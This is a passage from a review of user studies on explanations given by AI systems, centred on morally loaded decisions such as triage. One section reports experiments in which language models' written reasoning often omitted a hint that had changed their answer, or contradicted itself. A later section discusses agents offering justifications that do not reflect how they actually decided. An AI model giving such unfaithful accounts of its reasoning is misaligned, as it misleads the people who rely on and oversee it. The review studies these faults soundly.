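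Eleven per cent of 617 is about 68 papers from just three conferences in two years, which is already more than half of Suh and colleagues' 128. The 11% is approximate, because Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. But the 11% would have to be badly wrong for 128 to be close to the true number across the whole literature.

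Some reviewers collect only papers with human studies, so their counts can't be used to work out what share of all explanation papers include one. *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies, all on saliency maps, which highlight the image regions a classifier relied on. Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori, in *User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed 101 studies with human subjects, and Reinhard, Li and Peters (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, analysed 107 experiments. These sets may overlap, so adding the totals could count some studies twice.

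*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* is the most useful of these for checking the 0.7%, because its reviewers searched five databases without restricting the field. They screened titles and abstracts for user studies of explanations from working AI models, which left 1,346 papers. They discarded 967 of these because they were not about healthcare. After further exclusions, 274 healthcare papers remained, and 82 of them met all the criteria. If the same proportion of the 967 had met the other criteria, there would be about 290 more, for a total of around 370, or 2% of Suh and colleagues' 18,254. This estimate is rough, because the two searches differ and the reviewers rejected healthcare papers for several reasons besides the lack of a user study, but it suggests that the true figure for the whole literature is a few per cent.

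### Who takes part, and in which tasks

Nobody seems to have counted how many of these studies used a moral task. Reviewers have recorded participants' expertise, the task's field, and sometimes the stakes, which together give indirect evidence of how common moral tasks are.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies, two thirds of which had fewer than 100 participants. Of the 121, 57 reported what participants knew about the field and 35 used domain experts. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the vast majority of such studies recruit non-experts, and most don't report enough about participants' expertise for readers to compare results. In medicine, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a review of 69 studies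 of explainable AI for cancer, 83% of which excluded clinicians.

In 20 of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers. They classified hotel reviews, identified birds, solved mazes and planned trips. Raees and Papangelis put only four of the 22 studies in "critical" domains: one on medical diagnosis, two on prescribing drugs and one on predicting whether offenders will reoffend. In a larger review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (2026), Raees, Khan and colleagues argue that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decision-making scenarios.

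A high-stakes task does not always raise a moral question, though. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz et al., 2025) adopts a distinction between real-world scenarios, where an AI's decisions can affect people's lives, and illustrative ones, where little depends on them. Checking a scan for a tumour and deciding who gets the last intensive care bed are both real-world scenarios, but whether a tumour is present is a factual question, while who should get the bed is a moral one. A review that sorts studies by stakes puts both tasks in the same group.

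Research on human-agent teams includes more explicitly moral content, but it tends to vary the agent's conduct rather than the type of explanation it gives. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), for example, describes studies of whether people lose trust in an AI teammate that behaves unethically, and how the teammate might repair that trust. The evidence that moral tasks are rarer than other tasks is therefore fairly strong but indirect, and a proper count would be useful.

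### Reasons that apply to all human studies

Researchers often blame cost. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, attributes the reliance on laypeople and oversimplified tasks partly to the considerable resources needed to test with experts. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a similar explanation for machine learning researchers, but call it anecdotal. Suh and colleagues came across papers with two or three experts, which is also consistent with a shortage of willing specialists. This is reasonable evidence that expert studies are expensive, although it is mostly testimony. It is less clear that cost explains the shortage of *moral* tasks, because an hour of a nurse's time costs the same whether the nurse is reading charts or allocating beds, and researchers have run at least 82 user studies in healthcare.

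The publication record suggests that incentives are part of the reason so few explanations are tested with people. Of the 617 conference papers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test fidelity, which researchers can do without participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and only four (11.8%) had evaluated their explanations with a user study. Researchers may work this way because reviewers and employers reward new methods, which is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. Some may simply prefer building methods to running experiments. Awareness of the problem doesn't seem to be enough to fix it. Eleven of the 253 papers Suh and colleagues reviewed cited a well-known 2017 critique of explainable AI that had found no empirical testing in 23 workshop papers, and five of those eleven had no human evaluation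 either.

There is good evidence that machine learning and human-computer interaction research are divided. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 133 empirical studies of human-agent teams for *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*. They excluded the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the AI conference AAAI from their search because many papers there lacked solid work with participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues did the reverse and surveyed machine learning conferences, while acknowledging that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues. A third group works in information systems, where Herz and Klesel (2026) reviewed 44 studies with human participants in *Theorizing Explanations* and worried that the theoretical grounding was weak. Moral psychologists would be the natural people to design the dilemmas. Probably few of them work with any of these groups, though this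 is conjecture.

### Reasons specific to moral tasks

The lack of an agreed right answer is the best supported of the reasons that apply especially to moral tasks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, focuses on tools that predict risk before trial, at sentencing and at parole. It notes that the same questions are much harder to study when the outcome is intrinsically difficult to measure, such as whether a legal opinion is correct. With risk predictions, a record eventually shows whether the person was arrested again, and researchers can score participants against it. But doing so replaces a moral question (should this person be detained?) with a factual one (will this person reoffend?). Although the measurement problem is well documented, researchers would have to be asked how often it makes them avoid moral tasks, because that is not well documented.

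Research ethics may also help explain why moral tasks are rarer, though this is more speculative. Randomly giving doctors different explanations while real patients wait for a bed could harm those patients, and an ethics board might well refuse approval. Repeatedly deciding who goes without care may also distress participants. But evidence that ethics boards have stopped such studies is lacking. The risk to patients also applies only to field experiments, because simulations involve no real patients.

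Simulations are also hard to build. The patients' symptoms must change, the beds must fill up, and the agent must act and explain itself as this happens. Van der Waa and colleagues present their triage software as a reusable testbed, and Van den Bosch and colleagues did reuse it. Many researchers avoid much less engineering than this. Seven of the 22 reliance studies used no real AI model, and the healthcare reviewers excluded 19 papers because the AI was simulated. It's reasonable to infer that the work of building a simulation deters researchers, especially when a written case needs no software beyond a questionnaire, but nobody has shown how many studies it has prevented.

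The reasons with the best evidence explain why human studies are scarce in general, but there is less evidence for the ones that would explain why moral tasks are even rarer. What would help depends on which reason matters most. A few shared testbeds would help a lot if the main obstacle is engineering, but they would do little for researchers who don't know how to score the results.

### Was the 2021 claim correct?

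Van der Waa and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet evaluated explanation types in a situated, morally salient task. Several earlier experiments appear to have done so, and their paper cites none of those described below.

Two studies come very close to testing explanation types in shared moral decisions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, gave people written cases about automated decisions, including loan applications, and compared several styles of explanation. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, did something similar with predictions of reoffending. Both studies explicitly compared explanations and raised a moral question by asking participants how fair or just the decisions seemed. But participants judged decisions that a system had already made, and their answers had no consequences.

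In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had participants make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with an algorithm's help. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the help could improve accuracy but did not ensure reliability or fairness. The experiment included an explanation as one of several ways to present the algorithm's advice, but it did not compare types of explanation. Participants estimated risks and did not decide what should happen to anyone.

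In medicine, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) had healthcare professionals use a prototype diagnostic aid with fuller or less detailed explanations. This task is closer to real work, but diagnosis is not usually a moral dilemma. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* points out that medical researchers also tend to study one explanation method without comparing it with alternatives.

| Type of study | Morally salient | Situated | Compares explanation types |
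|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness judgements about written cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predicting reoffending or loan default with an algorithm | Partly: participants estimate risk | No | No, in Green and Chen's experiment |
| Diagnosis with an AI aid | Usually not, despite the high stakes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Teams whose AI member behaves unethically | Yes | Varies | No, in the studies described above |
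| The 2021 triage simulation | Yes | Yes | No |

The claim is consistent with these examples only because it includes the word "situated". Without that word, it would have been wrong by at least three years, and readers will be misled if they take it to mean that nobody had compared explanations of morally loaded decisions. A systematic search to confirm the claim would have to go well beyond the usual keywords, because a study of explanations in triage, rescue or targeting may, like the 2021 study, have an abstract that doesn't include the term "explainable AI".

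## Evidence from tasks without moral stakes

Researchers have rarely tested explanations in moral tasks, so most of what they know about explanation types comes from tasks like judging book reviews, estimating the fat in a meal and cooking soup in a video game. These tasks have a correct answer or a score, so researchers can tell whether an explanation helped. They can also check, without participants, whether an explanation accurately reflects how the agent made its decision.

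### Checking an explanation against the agent

To test fidelity, researchers change the agent's inputs and see whether its output responds as the explanation implies. A common version for feature attributions is the deletion test. The triage rule is simple enough to run this test by hand on the nurse who scored 2.75:

1. Rank the factors by the weight the explanation gives them. The accurate attribution puts symptoms first (2.00), then age, profession and children (0.25 each), then gender (0).
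2. Delete the top factor, so that it adds nothing to the score, and run the agent again. Without symptoms, the nurse scores 0.75.
3. Delete the next factor as well, and carry on until none are left, recording the score each time.
4. Average the recorded scores. If the explanation has put the most important factors first, the score drops early and the average is low.
5. Compare the result with the average for a random ranking.

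| Ranking | Score after each deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate attribution | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.30 |
| Random order (expected values) | 2.20, 1.65, 1.10, 0.55, 0 | 1.10 |
| Gender first, symptoms last | 2.75, 2.50, 2.25, 2.00, 0 | 1.90 |

The test easily detects an explanation that reverses the ranking, but it is much worse at detecting the omission that matters most to the nurse. Suppose an explanation gives the right weights for symptoms, age and profession but gives children a weight of zero. Children and gender then tie for last place, and the average is either 0.30 or 0.35, depending on which of them the researcher deletes first. The explanation therefore scores as well as the accurate one, or almost as well, even though it omits the factor that determines whether the nurse goes to intensive care or the ward. Changing only that factor is a better way to detect the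 omission, because a childless nurse goes to the ward, which contradicts the explanation.

Deletion causes a further problem in complex models. A patient with no recorded symptoms is unlike anyone the model learned from, so a big change in the model's output may only mean the input was unusual.

Free-text explanations don't give factors numerical weights that can be ranked, so researchers test them by adding a known influence to the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of the reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning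 mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without planting any cues in the prompts. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, even if it gives plausible reasons for each answer. They found this kind of unfaithful reasoning in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

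Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus looks poor on the hint test and nearly perfect on the reversal test. The hint test counts only cases in which an outside influence has changed the answer, while the reversal test covers ordinary questions and catches only explanations that accompany contradictory answers. A single fidelity rate therefore means little without knowing how researchers measured it. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are not a guide to current ones. The hint test would work just as well in triage, though. A researcher could give a model the nurse's case with and without the children. If the assignment changes but the explanation never mentions children, the explanation isn't faithful.

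### Which explanation people prefer, and which one helps

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two shortcuts researchers often take when studying usefulness. One is to have people predict the AI's decision (a proxy task) instead of making the decision themselves. The other is to ask people which explanation they like.

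The task was to decide whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. Participants saw 24 photographs, and a simulated AI got 75% of them right. For half of the photographs, the AI's explanation showed four similar plates with known fat content. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people gave their own answer. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both types of explanation, and the rest saw either a recommendation without an explanation or no AI output.

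| | Predicting the AI's answer | Giving one's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that most people preferred | The one showing similar plates (62%) | The one listing ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either explanation | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI went wrong | 40% with similar plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar plates, 48% with ingredients |

People's preference reversed between the two experiments. When they gave their own answers, they preferred and trusted the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Pictures of similar plates could help people catch those mistakes. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, anyone who compared the pictures could see the mismatch.

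The two experiments differed in more than the task, which weakens the evidence from the reversal. Buçinca and colleagues used different participants in each, paid them different amounts, and told those predicting the AI's answer the true fat content. But the mismatch between preference and error-catching appeared among the same 65 people, so it doesn't depend on comparing the experiments. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

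Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. They suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more carefully. If so, asking doctors to think aloud during a triage study could change the behaviour the researchers want to observe.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports similar evidence from a small interview sample. Of 11 participants who preferred feature-based explanations, seven had done better with example-based ones.

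People also misjudge how much they have understood. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, who also led the triage study, Nieuwburg and colleagues had people imagine that they had diabetes and choose between a higher and a lower insulin dose than usual, with advice from a fictitious system. Some participants got rules, for instance that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal one above 30. Others got two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. A control group got no explanation. Both types of explanation were contrastive, so the experiments compared two ways of presenting a contrast.

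In the first experiment, with 45 people, the rules helped participants name the factor that had decided the advice and made them feel they understood the system better. But neither type of explanation made participants significantly better at predicting the system's advice in new situations, and their sense of how well they understood the system was unrelated to their performance on either test. Several participants said afterwards that they wanted to know why a rule held.

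Another 45 people took part in the second experiment, where they learned from feedback during practice that the system's advice was right only two thirds of the time. Both types of explanation made them follow the advice more often, but neither significantly improved their decisions. The evidence that explanations increased advice-following is stronger for past situations than for rules. The effect of rules only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), after the researchers had excluded one participant who rarely followed the advice. With only 45 people split among three groups, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

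### Explanations compared with a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had mostly used AIs that outperformed people at the task, so participants could improve just by following the AI more. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87.0%, so they would have done better by copying its every answer.

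Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence percentage, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a researcher. Some explanations supported only the recommended answer, and others also supported the runner-up, which makes them close to contrastive explanations.

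Teams of a person and the AI did better on average than either alone in all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions), but adding explanations to the AI's confidence score did not significantly improve the teams' performance. On beer reviews, for example, people were 89% accurate with the confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the recommendation. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the same explanation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious enough for people to learn to ignore it.

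They also tried an adaptive explanation, which included the case for the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw a version written by a researcher found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. The researcher-written version didn't make people significantly more accurate in either task. Every explanation came with the confidence score, so these experiments show what an explanation adds when people already see the score. They don't show how an explanation alone would compare with the score alone.

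### Results across hundreds of experiments

Meta-analyses can show whether such findings hold more widely. They put results from different tasks on one scale, using a measure such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

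*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis (generative AI only) |
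|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Providing an explanation | No significant difference | Linked to a larger gain over the person alone |

On average, AI helps people, but the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average can be used to predict the result of a particular task. In the 2024 analysis, combinations outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

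The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations. The 2024 analysis found so little effect from explanations or confidence scores that it suggested researchers pay less attention to them. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output (p = 0.002). That result is exploratory, because Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. They also examined each feature separately, so the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. The gain is relative to people working alone, so if the AI usually performed better than the people, explanations could have produced the gain just by making people follow the AI more, as they did in the insulin experiment. Language models may also write more useful explanations than the highlighted words of earlier systems, but the analysis can't separate these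 possibilities.

The finding on division of labour may matter more for triage. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations performed better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This held when they compared the combinations with the better partner alone. Dynamic task allocation divides work in this way, although the experiments presumably divided tasks by skill or convenience more often than by moral salience. The result is also exploratory, and the 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance.

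### Explanations while the work continues

People in the experiments on food, reviews and insulin could read for as long as they liked before answering, but in a team, the other member keeps acting while a person reads. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy et al., 2022) studied this in Minecraft, where a person and an agent gathered materials for a house that the person had to build. The agent gave either no explanation, a short phrase about its current decision, or a diagram of the decision tree that determined its actions.

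The researchers first had 48 people watch the game and answer questions about it. Both explanations helped viewers understand the agent's current decisions, but only the decision tree significantly helped them predict what it would do next. Then 30 other people played with the agent. Novices finished the house faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not make them faster. Experts were slower when they had explanations. The decision tree thus improved prediction without making either group faster, which supports the doubts about using prediction as a stand-in for performance. Players still rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent that explained nothing.

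Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a good idea of what the agent would do and lost time reading about it. That is plausible, but the contrast between experts and novices is tentative because the groups were small, with 17 experts and 13 novices. The split also came from the data, based on how fast people had built the house alone.

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested a simpler kind of information with 279 people. The player walked to one of several work stations, and an agent had to guess which one and bring the right tool. Whenever the player stepped away from a station, the agent sharply lowered its estimate of how likely that station was to be the goal. Some players could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and others never could.

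Seeing the agent's guesses made no detectable difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965) or the time taken (p = 0.928). Amitai and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that it made collaboration feel better. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and the conclusion rests on open-ended answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. For example, 36% of players without the display described being confused by the agent, while 49% of those who always had it described trying to influence the agent. Those are different themes, so the percentages don't show that one group enjoyed working with the agent more.

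The agents in both studies followed fairly simple methods specified by their designers. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used an agent that had learned to play the cooking game Overcooked by trial and error. A high-level part of the agent chose one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion, and a low-level part carried it out. This made explanations easy to produce, because the agent could announce the subtask it had actually chosen. Constant announcements overwhelmed people in a pilot, so the final version made them only at useful moments, such as when the player was in its way, and at most once every six seconds.

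Of the 38 participants, 14 got no explanations, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them. Average scores were 125 without explanations and 114 with them, but the difference wasn't significant. Players with explanations seemed to improve faster from round to round, but this wasn't significant either (p = 0.087), and the experiment was too small to detect any but large effects. The one clear difference was in how people rated their bond with the agent on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who heard the explanations rated it 3.23, compared with 4.26 for those who read them and 4.65 for those who got none.

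Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to broken expectations. The agent chose its subtask again at every moment, so it could truthfully announce one plan and then do something else. One participant complained that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". This was hard to miss when the announcements were spoken, but several people who received text didn't notice it until late in the game. The quality of the computer voice may also have lowered the ratings. The usual idea of fidelity doesn't cover the problem the participant described, because each announcement correctly reported the agent's choice at that moment but would still have misled a teammate who relied on it as a forecast.

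Explanations may still help teams despite the results from these games. Gyevnar and Towers point out that a team can score well without any explanation, which is especially likely in a simple game that people play several times. A test of explanations needs moments when a player who doesn't understand the agent will do worse.

### What carries over to moral decisions

Researchers can apply fidelity tests to moral decisions almost unchanged, because the tests compare an explanation with how the agent actually decides, not with a correct answer. They can test an agent's explanation of who should get the last intensive care bed as easily as its explanation of how it rated a beer review. Passing shows only that the explanation describes the agent's decision accurately. An agent that favours parents when allocating the bed would score very well if it accurately reported doing so, whether or not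 that preference is justified.

The difference between liking an explanation and benefiting from it should carry over to moral tasks too. It appeared in tasks involving food, reviews and Minecraft, with quite different explanations, and moral stakes seem unlikely to make people better judges of what helps them. The problem may well be worse in moral tasks. Buçinca and colleagues could detect the mismatch because they knew how much fat was on each plate. Someone who asks doctors which explanation they prefer for deciding who gets the last bed has no such check, and could easily recommend the more persuasive one.

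Reading an explanation also takes time in any task. High stakes might make people more willing to spend that time, but the delay can then harm others. A Minecraft expert who studies a decision tree just finishes a house a little later, but patients waiting for a triage doctor can get sicker while the doctor studies one.

The assumption that the same type of explanation will work best is much less safe. Showing people similar plates helped them catch mistakes because the mistakes were visible and people already knew the difference between churros and fries. In triage, showing similar past patients might also expose a factual error, such as a wrong age, but it would not expose a questionable priority. If the agent has always favoured parents, the past cases it shows will also be parents who got intensive care, and the doctor may take this as a sign that the decision is normal.

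The success of plain confidence scores may also not transfer to moral decisions in triage, even if doctors could agree on what counts as right. Participants in the review experiments learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could work out when to trust the AI. Triage doctors don't get that feedback on their moral choices.

The meta-analyses don't establish that a decision should be left to the AI whenever it performs better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing a team with a person alone makes sense where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. An explanation could also help a doctor answer for a decision without changing accuracy, for instance by helping the doctor tell the paramedic's family why the nurse got the bed. None of the experiments on plates, reviews, insulin or games measured whether participants could justify a decision to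 someone affected by it.

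## Studies that use written moral cases

Because people can judge a decision without taking part in it, many researchers use written cases to study explanations of morally salient decisions. They describe a decision that hurts or disadvantages somebody, add an explanation, and ask participants whether the decision was fair or who deserves the blame. Written cases cost little, so samples can run to thousands, and researchers can change a single sentence while keeping everything else the same.

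### Which explanations make a decision seem fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four ways of explaining an automated decision. Their cases concerned loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and all ended badly for the person concerned. In one, a 35-year-old driver called Sarah fails to qualify for the cheapest insurance. Participants might read any of these:

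- An *input influence* explanation lists the facts that counted for and against Sarah, with a weight for each. It is a feature attribution.
- A *sensitivity* explanation gives the change in each fact that would have led to a different outcome, so it works as a contrastive explanation.
- A *case-based* explanation describes a similar customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year.
- A *demographic* explanation gives statistics on how the system classifies people of the same age, gender or occupation.

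In the first online experiment, 325 people read 12 cases each, with one style of explanation throughout or with none. The style made little difference. It affected whether people thought the system had considered appropriate factors and, for loans only, whether they thought the process was fair (p = 0.046, barely significant). In the second experiment, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant, as if four lenders or insurers had each turned the person down. This time the style affected ratings of both the process and the factors. Case-based explanations were rated worst, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations.

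Binns and colleagues suspect that people who keep seeing one explanation style get used to it and pay attention to the case instead. If so, side-by-side comparisons exaggerate how much the choice of explanation type matters in ordinary use. For example, a hospital would probably install one system, and its doctors would see the same format hundreds of times.

The researchers also interviewed 19 people as they worked through the cases. Some objected to any statistical reasoning about individuals, and the paper's title comes from one of them. Others approved of sensitivity explanations because applicants could learn from them what to do differently, such as borrowing less. That advantage may not apply to triage. The paramedic who loses the last bed to the nurse can't change their age or profession, and the doctor needs to know whether those facts should count at all.

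Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand instead of generating them from a working model, so nobody can say whether a low fairness rating was deserved. This matters because a good explanation of an unfair decision should make the decision look unfair. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) built an experiment that could test whether explanations do this. They used the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to train two versions of a simple statistical model that predicted who would reoffend, and automatically generated the same four styles of explanation from the model. One version was trained on the raw records and predicted a higher risk for defendants because they were African American. The other was trained on records processed to reduce this bias.

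Each of 160 online workers saw one version of the model and one style of explanation, and rated the fairness of six predictions. Two of the six were for defendants whose prediction under the raw model would have changed if their race had been different. An explanation that exposes this dependence on race should lower the ratings of those two predictions without affecting the other four.

Participants rated the two affected predictions as less fair. The gap was larger with sensitivity explanations than with input influence explanations (p = 0.02), and the other differences between styles were weaker. A sensitivity explanation could show participants directly that the model would have made the opposite prediction for a white defendant. But this troubled only those who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third considered it fair or were neutral, and they rated the raw model no lower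 than the processed one.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Dodge and colleagues expected sensitivity explanations to stand out most with the raw model, but their first analysis found no such pattern (p = 0.66). The pattern appeared (p = 0.03) only after they added participants' attitudes to the analysis and simplified the statistical model step by step. The affected defendants were also all close calls, for whom the raw model's confidence averaged 52%. Someone who learned that similar defendants had split almost evenly might call the prediction unfair because it was little better than chance, without thinking about race.

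Even so, prior attitudes plausibly affect fairness ratings, and this is probably true in general. The triage doctor can learn from a contrastive explanation that a childless nurse would have gone to the ward. A doctor who thinks parenthood should count will take that as confirmation that the agent works properly. A fairness rating therefore reflects both what the explanation revealed and the reader's prior beliefs, and researchers can't separate the two unless they also ask about those beliefs.

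*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes later research in which participants rated both human and machine decisions as fairer when they got clear, individual reasons. The reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. This finding is useful to an organisation that wants people to accept its decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions deserved acceptance.

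### Moving from ratings to decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had participants make the decisions themselves. Forty-eight Americans without legal expertise read profiles of convicted criminals, each with a photograph, and granted or denied parole. They did this alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against one ethnic group and which facts contributed to the bias. The study tested only one type of explanation, comparing it with no explanation.

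Daish and colleagues designed the recommendations to be right half the time and generated the charts with random numbers, so neither could help participants choose correctly. They nevertheless report that participants became fairer. They measured this by taking the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for African American candidates and for white candidates, then averaging across participants.

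| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy gap between races | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap to expect from chance alone | About 27 points | About 19 points | About 14 points |

The last row is a rough calculation for people who treat both races identically and are right 60% of the time, which was about the average accuracy in all three conditions. Someone who makes eight decisions judges only four candidates of each race, so one extra mistake moves the gap by 25 points. With 32 decisions, these mistakes largely even out. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem with the unequal numbers. But the gaps they report are no larger than chance would produce, so the experiment gives little reason to think the chart reduced bias.

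They also report that denials became more accurate. The average share of a participant's denials that went to people who later reoffended rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. The 45% is also odd, because half the candidates in every condition reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all denials must have been right even without AI. The low average probably comes from participants who denied parole to very few of their eight candidates.

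The study's other results are easier to accept. Participants rated the version with the chart less usable (65 out of 100) than advice alone (73) or no AI (76). They agreed with the AI about equally often with the chart (57%) and without it (59%). In a test of their understanding, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, which seems generous for a warning people are supposed to act on.

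### Explaining an action and defending it

Explaining why an agent acted is different from arguing that it acted rightly. In the triage example, "0.25 of the score came from the patient's profession" explains why the nurse got the intensive care bed. "Hospitals should protect the staff who care for everyone else" justifies the decision by naming a value it served. But the triage rule doesn't contain that value, only a number that is there because a doctor ticked a box. A justification can therefore be persuasive, and even morally sound, but false as an account of how the agent decided.

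Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, compared justifications with mere explanations in three experiments with 3,596 people. The robots in these experiments faced conflicting norms, so any action would violate one norm and some observers would disapprove. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

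The large sample and the replication make this some of the strongest evidence that what an agent tells people about a moral decision changes how they see it. It is less clear whether the change is desirable. Unlike a list of weights, a justification gives people a value they can dispute. But a developer can attach the same justification to an agent whose decision didn't take that value into account, and readers of a written case couldn't tell. A doctor whose trust in an agent recovers after a decision they thought was wrong may also check the next one less carefully. To find out whether the recovered trust is warranted, researchers would have to show participants several decisions by each of two agents that give the same justification, only one of which acts on the stated value.

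The particular reason a robot gives seems to matter less. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (Banks and Koban, 2021), a robot gave one of five reasons for morally ambiguous behaviour: it was advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. The reason had no significant effect on participants' moral judgements or trust when they watched the robot on video, but it had a few effects when the robot was in the room. For instance, people held the robot less responsible for behaviour that bore on liberty and oppression if it said it was doing what was normal.

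This seems to conflict with the result on justifications, since "it was good" sounds more like a justification than "it was logical" does. The results may differ because a proper justification shows which norm the robot put first and a short appeal to goodness doesn't. The difference between the video and the live robot also raises a small concern about method, since it suggests that people may react differently to a described or filmed agent than to one that is physically present.

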